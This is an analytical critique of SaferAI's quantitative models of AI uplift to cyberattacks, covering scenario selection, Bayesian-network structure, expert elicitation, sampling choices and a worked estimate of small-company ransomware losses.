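| Invoice fraud | OC1: one amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Redirect the payment of a genuine invoice |
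| Data theft with bought credentials | OC2: one to three people, about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized holders of sensitive data, such as clinics, law firms and schools | Extort money by threatening to publish the data |
| Initial access broker | OC2: one to three people, about $10,000 | Firms with 50–250 employees | Steal login details and sell them to other criminals |
| Denial of service | OC3: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Disrupt a service, sometimes for ransom |
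| Ransomware, small firm | OC3: about ten people, about $1 million | Firms with 75–250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million | A ransom of about $100,000 |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3: about ten people, about $1 million | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | A ransom of about $1 million |
| Sabotage, small utility | OC4: 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | A regional US electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Cause a local blackout during a future crisis |
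| Sabotage, large utility | OC4: 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | A US electricity company serving several states, with 7–9 million customers | Black out about a million customers during a future crisis |
| Espionage | OC5: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steal designs, source code and project timelines |

Six of the nine scenarios involve financially attractive or data-rich targets. Both infrastructure scenarios concern electricity, so water and chemical plants have no separate model. No scenario involves transport or emergency services.

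Murray and colleagues list real cases for each scenario, and some fit better than others. For invoice fraud, they cite a man who posed as a construction company worker and redirected $470,000 in invoices, which is almost exactly the attack they model. For sabotage, they cite different incidents as precedents for different parts of the attack, such as getting in, reaching the control systems and cutting the power. One of their three examples of an access broker, Midnight Blizzard, is a poor match for the one to three people with $10,000 in the scenario, because the American and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

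### Small and large targets

SaferAI designed its two ransomware scenarios as a pair, and its two sabotage scenarios as another. Within each pair, the attacker's tier and general method stay the same, but one target is bigger, richer and better defended than the other. In the ransomware pair, the large firm pays about ten times the ransom of the small one, but its security is about one level higher on the maturity scale SaferAI uses. If AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets, the number of attackers and successful attacks should grow proportionally more for the large target than the small one.

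The pairs are a reasonable first test, but they can't track attackers who move between kinds of target. The modellers estimate each scenario separately, so a gang that turns to large firms is not automatically removed from the small-firm model. An increase in gangs attacking large firms could also come from newcomers rather than gangs that used to attack small firms. The ransomware pair also leaves out firms with revenue between $50 million and $250 million, which a gang moving up would probably attack first.

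The sabotage pair is harder to interpret because states choose targets for strategic reasons. In both scenarios, the attackers want to do serious damage without provoking full retaliation. AI could make a large utility easier to attack without making it a more attractive target. Murray and colleagues say that target uplift can't be calculated with a simple equation, and their results for the pairs are inconclusive.

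A more direct test would pair weak attackers with targets currently far beyond them, but the realism filter removes such combinations, which also cause a mathematical problem. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If that never happens today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate from scratch how many attackers there would be with AI.

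### What the filters do to the results

The expected-uplift filter selects attacks that the modellers already believe AI will help. SaferAI also inherited the original seven attack types from Rodriguez and colleagues, who had given priority to those likely to benefit from AI. Because SaferAI's nine scenarios were selected for AI relevance twice, the proportion that show uplift is not an estimate of the proportion of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

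Leaving out attacks that AI does not affect matters more for percentage increases than for dollar increases. Suppose the modelled attacks cost $1 billion a year without AI and $2 billion with it, while all other attacks cost $9 billion either way. The modelled losses double, but total losses rise by only 10%, from $10 billion to $11 billion. The added loss is $1 billion whether or not the other attacks are counted, so leaving them out would mislead only someone who took the doubling to apply to all cybercrime.

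The filter can also miss attacks where AI helps in ways nobody expected. It doesn't guarantee a finding of uplift, since two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, gave a lower risk with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it.

The prevalence filter creates a different bias by leaving out attacks that have never happened or never been reported, since neither has a record of prevalence. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and common advanced attacks are. This matters most for SaferAI's OC4 and OC5 scenarios, and for the state operations that were left off the list.

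SaferAI's large-utility scenario goes beyond past experience, but much less far than some other scenarios. The worst grid cyberattack on record caused roughly 70,000 person-days without power. If SaferAI's million customers lost power for one day, and each customer were one person, the disruption would be on the order of ten times larger. The week-long catastrophic blackout in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series amounts to about 700 million person-days, several hundred times the SaferAI figure under those assumptions. SaferAI's set also contains no self-spreading worm, although Google DeepMind's basket includes WannaCry and NotPetya.

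Whether this omission is serious depends on what the models are for. GovAI points out that companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents. Common crimes are a sensible starting point for estimating losses in an ordinary year. A history of them is much less useful for deciding whether an AI system could enable a catastrophe. For that, the modeller has to start from the catastrophe and work out what attackers would need, as GovAI did for worms and the power grid.

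### The access-broker problem

Criminals often divide an attack between them, which makes it hard to decide where a scenario should end. An initial access broker breaks into companies and sells the access. In SaferAI's scenario, the broker sends phishing emails that trick employees into installing an infostealer, a program that collects login details. The broker's part in the attack ends once the details are offered for sale on a criminal marketplace.

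Most of the harm from an infostealer comes if a buyer uses the stolen login details in another attack. Before then, the victim has lost little more than the cost of removing the infostealer. Murray and colleagues modelled the work of the brokers who sell these details in some depth, including the number of brokers, the phishing campaigns they run, the emails in each campaign and the chance that the infostealer works. They estimated the buyer's part much more roughly, by assuming how often stolen credentials lead to a successful attack and how much such an attack costs.

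The part of a scenario that is modelled roughly can account for most of the estimated loss. Suppose brokers infect 1,000 companies and each company spends $5,000 on cleaning up, or $5 million in total. If 1% of the infections lead to a ransomware attack costing $1 million, the ten attacks add $10 million and the total is $15 million. If 3% do, the total is $35 million. Changing this assumption about buyers by two percentage points more than doubles the estimated loss, even if the modellers have studied the brokers carefully.

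Murray and colleagues also included only one use of the credentials, ransomware. Buyers could instead use them to steal data for extortion, as in the data theft scenario, so the broker model leaves out some of the harm that brokers make possible. Adding data theft to the broker model would make its losses overlap with those in the data theft model, which would complicate adding up losses across scenarios.

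Murray and colleagues suggest chaining models as one solution, so that the broker model's output becomes an input to another model, such as the one for ransomware against small firms. The gang in the ransomware model gets in through a flaw in a web application, so the modellers would first have to replace that step with a login using bought credentials. The data theft model would be easier to connect because it already starts with bought credentials. Either way, the modellers would need to know how many of the credentials on sale are bought, and how many still work when someone tries them.

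## How the network turns attack steps into expected annual loss

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network that runs from an AI system's benchmark results to the expected annual loss. The intermediate variables are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. The modellers build up the probability of success tactic by tactic.

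### From benchmark results to loss

The network starts with two root nodes (nodes with no incoming arrows). One is for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and the other is for BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Each node's value is the hardest task on its benchmark that the AI system can complete in a single try. The modellers can set this value to a known result, or spread probability over several results if they are unsure how capable the system is or if attackers use several systems.

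Arrows run from the two benchmark nodes to the tactics and the three quantities. Each tactic or quantity depends on only one benchmark. If it depended on both, experts would have to estimate its value for every pair of benchmark results. With five levels per benchmark, that would mean 25 estimates instead of five.

Suppose an attack requires three tactics, and attackers with a certain AI system succeed at them 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 12% of the time. If 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year and each successful attack does $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $24 million a year. A better AI system that adds ten percentage points to each tactic raises overall success to 21% and the expected loss to $42 million a year, even if no new gangs join.

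### Why SaferAI rejected full attack trees

An attack tree models a break-in in more detail, mapping the alternative routes to the attacker's goal and the steps along each route. Murray and colleagues considered drawing one for a typical company network and using it to represent all similar companies. They decided against it because a single network can't show how AI's usefulness varies between networks, and because little data exists on specific set-ups.

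A tree would also need too many estimates. The model of ransomware against a small company has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert gives 50 estimates per round. A tree with 100 steps would need 500. If the chance of success at one step also depended on which of ten earlier steps had worked, that step alone would need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and many would be guesses because there is so little data.

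In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also considered attack graphs, which become unwieldy for large networks, and Markov models, which track how a system moves between states over time but need quantities that people rarely observe. They chose a Bayesian network that covers one year and contains small tree-like pieces.

Modellers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which steps contribute most to the risk. But a list of specific routes will miss some that real attackers use. An expert who estimates the overall chance of "getting in" can allow for routes nobody has listed. Also, if experts answering narrow questions each picture a different route, their combined answers may not describe any real attack.

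### Which tactics get a node

SaferAI's modellers go through the 14 ATT&CK tactics and leave one out if failing at it would not clearly ruin the attack. They also leave out tactics whose failures they have already counted elsewhere. In the small-company ransomware model, the attackers both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and the tactics come out as follows:

| Tactic | Attacker's goal | Treatment |
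|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find suitable targets | Fixed at 100% |
| Resource development | Obtain tools and infrastructure | Fixed at 100% |
| Initial access | Get into the victim's systems | Estimated |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Estimated |
| Persistence | Keep access over time | Left out, because a fast attack can do without it |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | Estimated |
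| Defence evasion | Avoid detection | Left out, because other tactics include it |
| Credential access | Steal login details | Left out, because it overlaps with privilege escalation |
| Discovery | Learn what is on the network | Estimated |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | Estimated |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | Estimated |
| Command and control | Direct compromised machines from outside | Estimated |
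| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | Estimated |
| Impact | Encrypt the data and extort payment | Estimated as separate techniques |

The modellers split a tactic into techniques only if AI might help with some of them more than others, and they include only techniques essential to the scenario. They don't split a tactic that nearly always succeeds, because the extra detail would hardly change the result. They also don't split one when they know too little about how the attackers work, as with many state operations.

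In the ransomware model, only the impact step met these conditions. The team separated encrypting files from negotiating the ransom because it saw little scope for language models to help with encryption but thought they might help with negotiation.

### The product rule

An attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds. Probability theory gives the chance of that as a product:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

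Here, s₁ means success at the first tactic, and the vertical bar means "given". The third term is the chance of success at the third tactic for attackers who succeed at the first two. The order of the terms need not match the order of events in the attack.

Each step's probability needs to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because attackers who get far tend to be more skilled than average. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. At the first step, 60% of attackers succeed. Three-quarters of that group are skilled, so the group's success rate at the second step is 75%. Of those who reach the third step, 90% are skilled and 84% succeed. The overall chance of completing all three steps is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84, or about 38%. Using 60% for every step would give about 22%.

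Murray and colleagues simplify the rule by asking experts to consider only the previous tactic and the benchmark result, B:

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

They justify this by saying that the whole attack fails if any tactic fails, but that is not quite enough. In the example, if an attacker could fail the first step and still pass the second, then knowing only that someone had passed the second would leave a 75% chance of passing the third, not 84%. Overall success would come out at about 34% instead of 38%. The shortcut is exact if "success at the previous tactic" means that the attack has got this far with nothing failed. SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, describes the probabilities as conditional on success at all previous tactics, and experts need to understand the question in the same way.

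The network also links tactics through the benchmark result. A capable AI system may help with several tactics at once, so their probabilities rise together when the benchmark result improves.

An attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each tactic, so small errors compound. With nine tactics, an 80% chance for each gives an overall chance of 13%, while 85% gives 23%. An expert who estimates 80% for every tactic when the true figure is 85% therefore underestimates the expected loss by more than 40%, even though a five-point error would be hard to notice on any one tactic.

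SaferAI also uses the tactic probabilities to find where attackers fail most. It takes the logarithm of each probability, which turns the product into a sum, and calculates each tactic's share of the total. For tactics with success probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, the shares are 60%, 31% and 9%. SaferAI calls the tactics with the largest shares bottlenecks, whereas Google DeepMind uses the term for the stages that take the most effort.

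### AND, OR and CHOICE

When the modellers split a tactic into techniques, they have to specify how the techniques combine. Suppose technique A works 30% of the time and technique B works 40% of the time.

- AND: the attacker needs both. If the two are independent, the chance is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%.
- OR: either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.12, or 58%. The subtraction is there because the first two terms count the cases where both work twice.
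- CHOICE: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one. If a quarter of attackers choose A and the rest choose B, the chance is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 37.5%.

Murray and colleagues illustrate CHOICE with an attacker who can get data out either through a hidden network channel or by having an insider carry it on a USB stick. Trying one method rules out the other because it could expose the attacker.

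The OR result depends heavily on the two techniques succeeding independently. If the same weakness in the defences lets both through, B may work whenever A does, and the chance that at least one works is only 40%. If they never work in the same cases, the chance is 70%.

Modellers often add a "leak" term to an OR node to account for routes they have not thought of. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. A 5% chance that some unlisted route works would raise the 58% to about 60%. Omitting the term slightly understates attackers' success, and the understatement is larger when the listed routes rarely work.

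The methodology also allows for several complete paths through an attack, although the nine cyber models don't use this. Suppose A and B are two independent ways in that work 30% and 40% of the time, and both lead to the same later step, which works half the time. The chance that at least one way in works is 58%, so the attack's chance of success is 58% × 50%, or 29%. Treating the paths as two independent attacks with chances of 15% and 20% gives 32%, which is too high because it lets the attacker try the later step twice. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps separately.

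### From an expert's range to a distribution

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The modellers fit a curve to these answers.

For probabilities they use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so the modellers use PERT distributions, a form of beta distribution with adjustable ends that was designed for estimating how long project tasks take. A PERT distribution has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is:

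mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The fitted curve usually extends beyond the expert's own lowest and highest values. If an expert is 90% sure that there are between 10 and 40 gangs, the other 10% of the probability has to lie outside that range.

Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value because, according to research they cite, experts tend to report that value rather than an average. The most likely value is a poor substitute for the mean when a distribution is lopsided, as this invented scenario shows:

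| Factor | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 100 | 300 | 120 |
| Probability of success | 0% | 10% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $220,000 |

The probability here follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, and the other three factors follow PERT distributions. Multiplying the most likely values gives $10 million a year. If the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean loss, $66 million a year. No single factor's mean is much more than twice its most likely value, but the four ratios multiply to more than six.

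The width of a range therefore affects the expected loss even when the best guess stays the same, so modelled risk may fall only because an expert gave a narrower range. If an expert narrowed the damage range to between $50,000 and $250,000 and still thought $100,000 most likely, the mean damage would fall to about $117,000 and the expected loss to $35 million.

SaferAI's results are also skewed this way. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on a small company by AI-assisted attackers, the mean loss is higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. The research paper compares means, while SaferAI's online summary plots medians for the same scenario. The two sets of figures are not interchangeable, because the median, which half the results exceed, can be far below the mean in a skewed distribution.

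### Sampling one expert at a time

The Monte Carlo simulation combines the distributions by repeating these steps many times:

1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Set the benchmark results.
3. Draw a value for every tactic and quantity from that expert's distributions.
4. Multiply them to get a yearly loss.

Taking all the values from one expert keeps the scenario consistent with that expert's view. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts with a 2% chance. The first predicts 100 successes a year and the second predicts two, for an average of 51. Choosing an expert at random for each factor would give an average of 550 attempts and a 6% chance, or 33 successes, and would produce combinations that neither expert believes in.

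The result is a mixture that weights each expert's distribution equally. If the experts disagree strongly, the mixture can have separate peaks with little in between, which accurately reflects their disagreement. But its mean can depend mostly on one expert. If eight experts expect a loss of $1 million and the ninth expects $100 million, the mean is $12 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 93% of it.

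Murray and colleagues simulate uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance variation in losses from year to year. If the experts were certain that a $100 million attack happens once every ten years on average, every run of the simulation would return an annual loss of $10 million, although no actual year would have a loss of that size.

This limits what anyone can claim from the results. The network can support claims about expected annual damage, such as the methodology paper's example of 90% confidence that it will exceed $1 billion. The paper's other example, a given probability that damage in a single year will exceed a given amount, would need a second round of simulation to account for random variation between years. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

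### Partial success and repeated tactics

In the network, each tactic either succeeds completely or fails completely, but real attacks can partly succeed. A cybersecurity expert who reviewed the ransomware estimates commented that extortionists often need only about 60% of the data they wanted. Experts may disagree about whether getting that much counts as success at collection.

The model counts no damage from an attack that fails, but a gang that can't reach most of the victim's machines may still encrypt a few. If, out of 100 attempts, ten succeed fully and cost $1 million each, and another 20 succeed partly and cost $100,000 each, the model counts $10 million and misses $2 million. The ransomware scenario requires both theft and encryption, so failing to copy the data out also counts as failure. A real gang could encrypt the files anyway and still demand payment.

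Partial failures can also affect later steps. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in but leaves identifying traces. The attack continues, perhaps with a greater chance of detection later, but the network records only that initial access succeeded.

The network gives each tactic only one probability, although attackers often use the same tactic several times. Suppose an attacker doing lateral movement has a 70% chance of succeeding at the first move between machines and, having found a method that works, a 90% chance at each further move. The overall chance of success is 57% for three moves and 46% for five. An expert has to guess how many moves an attack needs, allow for the later ones being easier, and combine these into one number. The network has fewer nodes partly because experts do more of the modelling in their heads, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge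 makes the question harder and may make the answers worse.

### Steps fixed at 100%

In several models, reconnaissance and resource development have a 100% chance of success. An attacker who finds no target or has no tools never starts an attack, so the modellers count these cases as fewer attempts rather than as failed attacks.

Fixing the probability of preparation at 100% also solves a counting problem in the access-broker model. A broker prepares once for a campaign of hundreds or thousands of emails, but an attack on a particular company begins only when someone there clicks. With preparation fixed, all the remaining probabilities refer to one target. The modellers must then count attempts and measure the probability of success from the same step. If 10,000 emails lead to 200 clicks and 10% of the clicks lead to an infection, the broker gets 20 infections. Multiplying the 10% by the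 number of emails would wrongly give 1,000.

AI may still improve the quality of preparation. Since preparation's success probability is already 100%, the benefit has to appear elsewhere in the model. Better research on a target, for example, might make phishing emails more convincing, which should raise the chance of initial access. An expert who considers only AI's direct help with initial access will miss this effect. Even if the expert includes it, the gain will appear under initial access, not reconnaissance, in a breakdown by tactic.

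The problem matters because weaponization and reconnaissance, the stages closest to these two tactics, made up more than half of the average attack cost in Google DeepMind's survey. If AI mainly lowers the cost of preparation, SaferAI's network can represent that only as more attackers, more attempts or better results at later steps.

The modellers also save experts' time by not asking how AI changes any probability that starts at 85% or more. Each of these probabilities can rise only a little, but the combined effect can be larger. In the small-company ransomware model, this rule would hold discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration at their baseline values, the most likely of which multiply to about 59%. An AI system that made all four certain to succeed would multiply the overall probability of success by about 1.7, but the network's estimate would not change.

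### A simulation that runs only forwards

A fully specified Bayesian network can estimate the chance of a break-in from a company's security measures. It can also estimate which measure probably failed if a break-in occurs. The methodology paper lists this ability to combine evidence and update estimates among the reasons for choosing a Bayesian network.

SaferAI's cyber networks lack much of that ability. Murray and colleagues say that, because each tactic depends only on the previous one and the benchmark, the network can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed given success at another. It can calculate the overall chance of success, which is what they need. In practice, it works as a forward simulation that turns estimates into a distribution of losses.

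The network therefore doesn't update its inputs from incident data. If twice as many small companies suffered ransomware attacks next year as the model predicted, someone would have to investigate whether the error lay in the number of gangs, their attempts or their success rate, then change the inputs by hand. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incident data.

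The four main risk factors are also independent of one another once the simulation has picked an expert and a benchmark result. In reality, a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. Leaving out that link makes the mean loss too low, for the same reason that mixing up the two experts' answers gave 33 successes instead of 51. The modellers could connect the factors with a copula, a function that makes variables rise and fall together, but they have not because experts would have to estimate the strength of each connection, and poor estimates might make the results worse.

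### Asking for the total instead

A commenter on SaferAI's summary questions whether the calculation is worth doing, and proposes describing the AI system to experts in detail and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. The experts could then allow for things the multiplication leaves out, such as attackers rushing to a profitable kind of attack, or companies spending more on defence as losses grow.

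SaferAI's team agrees that its models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. It defends splitting the risk into steps by saying that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. It cites a textbook reporting that dividing a question improves estimates, though the supporting studies date from 1988 to 1996. A single total would also not show which steps contribute most to the risk. But the team is unsure whether better answers to the individual questions still improve the result once the model combines them.

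The commenter's strongest objection is that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that a model chosen by the organisers hides this disagreement. SaferAI answers that experts who disagree about a total may just be picturing different attacks.

SaferAI wants to check its detailed models against direct estimates of the total loss, but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. The case for this check is strong, because errors of five percentage points per tactic are hard to notice in individual answers but can produce a large error in the total. The experts in the ransomware study were already giving 50 estimates per round, so asking each of them for the total loss at each level of AI capability would have added little work.

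## A worked baseline: ransomware against a small company

Murray and colleagues published the full working for one of their nine baselines, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI later said in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that it would release all nine models. Ransomware is a good worked example because it is becoming the leading source of cyber losses, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Murray and colleagues estimate that one kind of ransomware attack, by gangs without AI, costs about $102 million a year worldwide.

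The ten-person gang in this scenario is an affiliate, meaning it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group, the operator, which takes about 20% of each ransom. The modellers' main example of an operator is LockBit. Affiliates used its software in about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, collecting $91 million.

Its victims, companies with 75 to 250 employees, handle the basics of security well but have left a known flaw unpatched in an internet-facing system. The gang demands money both to unlock the encrypted files and to keep the stolen copies private, which is known as double extortion.

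### Ten gangs or 200

The working mentions 200 ten-person gangs in one place and ten in another. The larger number covers all such gangs, and the smaller one covers those that fit the scenario. The modellers get from one to the other as follows:

1. They assume 700 affiliates of all sizes. LockBit had 193 at its peak, so they give the three largest operators 150 each and five others 50 each.
2. About a third of the affiliates are ten-person gangs, which they round to 200.
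3. Of these, 40% attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80.
4. Of those, 40% use double extortion, which leaves 32.
5. Of those, 29% get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten.

The expected loss is proportional to the number of gangs. With 200 gangs, it would be about $2 billion a year, but that figure would cover every ten-person gang and assumes each does as much damage as one of the ten in the model.

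The starting figure of 700 is weak because the modellers count the affiliates of only eight operators, though they estimate that about 80 are active. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because the three largest operators accounted for 53% of attacks, according to one of their sources. If those three had 450 affiliates and everyone else's affiliates were equally active, the total would be about 850.

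The 40% figure for double extortion is also uncertain. Some of the modellers' sources found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, while another found it in only 30% of attacks that involved encryption. Murray and colleagues chose 40% because its source had the most directly usable number. Using 83% would raise the number of gangs to 19 and nearly double the loss, but it would wrongly include gangs that steal data without encrypting anything.

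Several of these percentages are shares of attacks, but the modellers apply them to gangs. If 29% of attacks start with a software flaw, most gangs may exploit flaws some of the time, rather than 29% of gangs doing so every time. The expected loss is about the same either way, because 32 gangs spending 29% of their time on such attacks do about as much as ten gangs working on them full-time. "Ten attackers" is therefore better understood as an amount of work than as a count of separate gangs.

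The modellers vary the percentages in steps 2 to 4 to get a low estimate of one gang and a high estimate of 40. They keep the 700 fixed, so the range doesn't account for any error in that number.

### Choosing 200 attempts a year

An attempt starts when the gang tries to exploit the flaw at a particular company. Scanning the internet for vulnerable companies does not count. The modellers conclude that money does not limit the number of attempts, because tools cost only a few thousand dollars a month and the operator takes its share only when a victim pays. They also see no shortage of vulnerable companies. They then estimate the number in three ways:

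- Working capacity gives 150. Half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 days of one person's time, which the modellers round up to five. With six of its ten members working on attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. The modellers halve this because people have to wait for each other, which gives about 150 a year.
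- Past successes give 350. The modellers assume three or four successful attacks per person per year. If 10% of attempts succeed, that takes about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for the gang.
- Income needs give 400. The modellers suppose that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 12 ransoms take 400 attempts.

They settle on 200, giving most weight to working capacity, with a low estimate of 75 and a high estimate of 500.

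The figures of 350 and 400 both rely on a success rate near 10%, but the model's rate is 6.4%. At that rate, they would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the high estimate. A gang that made 200 attempts at 6.4% would succeed about 13 times and collect about four ransoms a year, a third of what it needs according to the income argument. Either gangs need less income than that argument implies, or the model's number of attempts or success rate is too low.

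Another problem with the 350 is that most of the records behind it count successes per affiliate. Murray and colleagues treat these as successes per person and multiply by ten, although elsewhere they use "affiliate" to mean the whole gang. LockBit, for example, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Other records give four to six. Only the records of two convicted LockBit affiliates, with at least four and six successes a year, clearly concern individuals.

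The 700 affiliates contain about 3,000 people under the modellers' own assumptions, or a little over four each. If each affiliate succeeds four times a year, a ten-person gang would succeed about nine times at the same rate per person. With a 10% success rate, that would take about 90 attempts, not 350.

### A 6.4% chance of success

The table gives the modellers' estimates for each tactic. Low and high are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Each entry in the last column is the product of the most likely values from the first row down to that row.

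| Tactic | Low | Most likely | High | Attempts that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, resource development | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Execution | 20% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% | 21% |
| Discovery | 70% | 85% | 95% | 17.9% |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 65% | 80% | 11.6% |
| Collection | 75% | 90% | 95% | 10.4% |
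| Command and control | 80% | 90% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration | 70% | 85% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Impact (encryption) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |

In full, the calculation is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

Nearly four in five attempts fail at one of the first three estimated tactics. The modellers' ranges are also widest for these tactics, which suggests they know least about them. A gang that gets through all three has administrator's rights on a network with few internal barriers, so the later steps are easier.

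The victim may refuse to pay even after a successful attack. Murray and colleagues estimate a 30% chance of payment (range 15% to 50%) and include it in the damage figure rather than in the 6.4%.

The modellers estimated all nine probabilities by judgement after looking up how common various defences are, rather than by counting attempts and successes. For privilege escalation, they note that 34% of medium-sized companies and 87% of large ones use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. For collection, they cite a finding that only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data, and for impact, a finding that 58% of backups fail during recovery. Such figures can suggest that a tactic is easier or harder, but they can't show whether privilege escalation works 60% or 80% of the time.

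The 60% success rate for initial access is a guess based on little evidence. The modellers' main source on software flaws does not report how often attempts to exploit them succeed. Another source found reliable, ready-made attack code for only 206 of the flaws published in 2023, or 0.77%. Gangs choose flaws from that small group, which is a reason to expect a high success rate.

### $815,000 per success

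The damage estimate has two parts, the ransom and the cost of recovery:

| Cost per successful attack | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is 30% of $550,000, the estimated mean payment. This mean is well above the roughly $100,000 the gang hopes for in the scenario because it is scaled up from a median. The security company Sophos reported an average payment of $106,000 in 2025 for companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues treat this as a median and multiply it by five, because in an earlier Sophos survey a few enormous demands made the mean ransom demand about five times the median.

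That step takes a ratio calculated from ransom demands and applies it to payments from a different year, but it has little effect on the result because recovery costs make up 80% of the damage. If $106,000 were already the mean, the expected ransom would fall to about $32,000, but total damage would fall by only 16%.

The recovery figure comes from the same 2025 Sophos survey, in which companies with 100 to 250 employees reported an average cost of $638,000 for downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business. Respondents reported only their own organisations' costs, so the figure excludes losses to customers and suppliers.

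### The $102 million total

Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and multiply:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The baseline has 2,000 attempts, of which 128 succeed. Its estimated loss is lower than the mean because it uses the most likely value for each input. The PERT formula, with the low and high estimates as the minimum and maximum, gives means of 13.5 gangs, 229 attempts per gang, a 5.7% chance of success and damage of $918,000 per successful attack. Multiplying these gives a loss of about $162 million, more than 50% above the baseline. A proper simulation would give a somewhat different number.

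Murray and colleagues make two sanity checks, one of them on the criminals' income. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member, of which perhaps $150,000 would remain after the operator's share and other costs. That is well above the $30,000 salary they assume for a Russian cybersecurity professional, but well below the earnings of one convicted LockBit affiliate, who extorted $1.9 million in about three years. They find the result plausible.

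The other check compares the model with worldwide ransom payments. The ten gangs have 100 members and collect about $20 million. If all 3,000 people working as affiliates collected as much per person, the total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of gangs cancels out. The modellers multiply income per person by 3,000, so they would get about $600 million whether the model contained one gang or 40. Both checks also test only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage, so neither can detect an error in the recovery cost.

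Gangs' own claims also provide a check that doesn't require the number of attempts or the success rate. In one 2025 count, gangs claimed 600 to 800 attacks a month, or about 8,400 a year. If ten-person gangs, which have two-thirds of the people, carried out two-thirds of the attacks, they would account for 5,600. Applying the same 40%, 40% and 29% leaves about 260 attacks a year, twice the model's 128. Gangs may exaggerate, and this check assumes the three percentages are right. With data this poor, a factor of two is fairly good agreement, and it suggests that the model's number of successful attacks is at least the right order of magnitude.

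### Where the numbers come from

Companies that sell security products or services supplied much of the data, and their figures often differ severalfold. Coveware, which handles ransomware cases for victims, reported an average ransom of about $550,000 across companies of all sizes, while the security company CrowdStrike reported $2.73 million. Coveware and Chainalysis found that about 30% of victims pay. Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back, so the total share who paid must have been higher.

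This is partly because the sources measure different things. Sophos asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack, which raises its averages. Some sources report what gangs demand and others what victims pay, and many give an "average" without specifying whether it is a mean or a median. Murray and colleagues noticed the bias in the Sophos survey but used its figures because they consider it reliable. They also used it for recovery costs, the largest part of the damage estimate, so that part may be too high for a typical attack.

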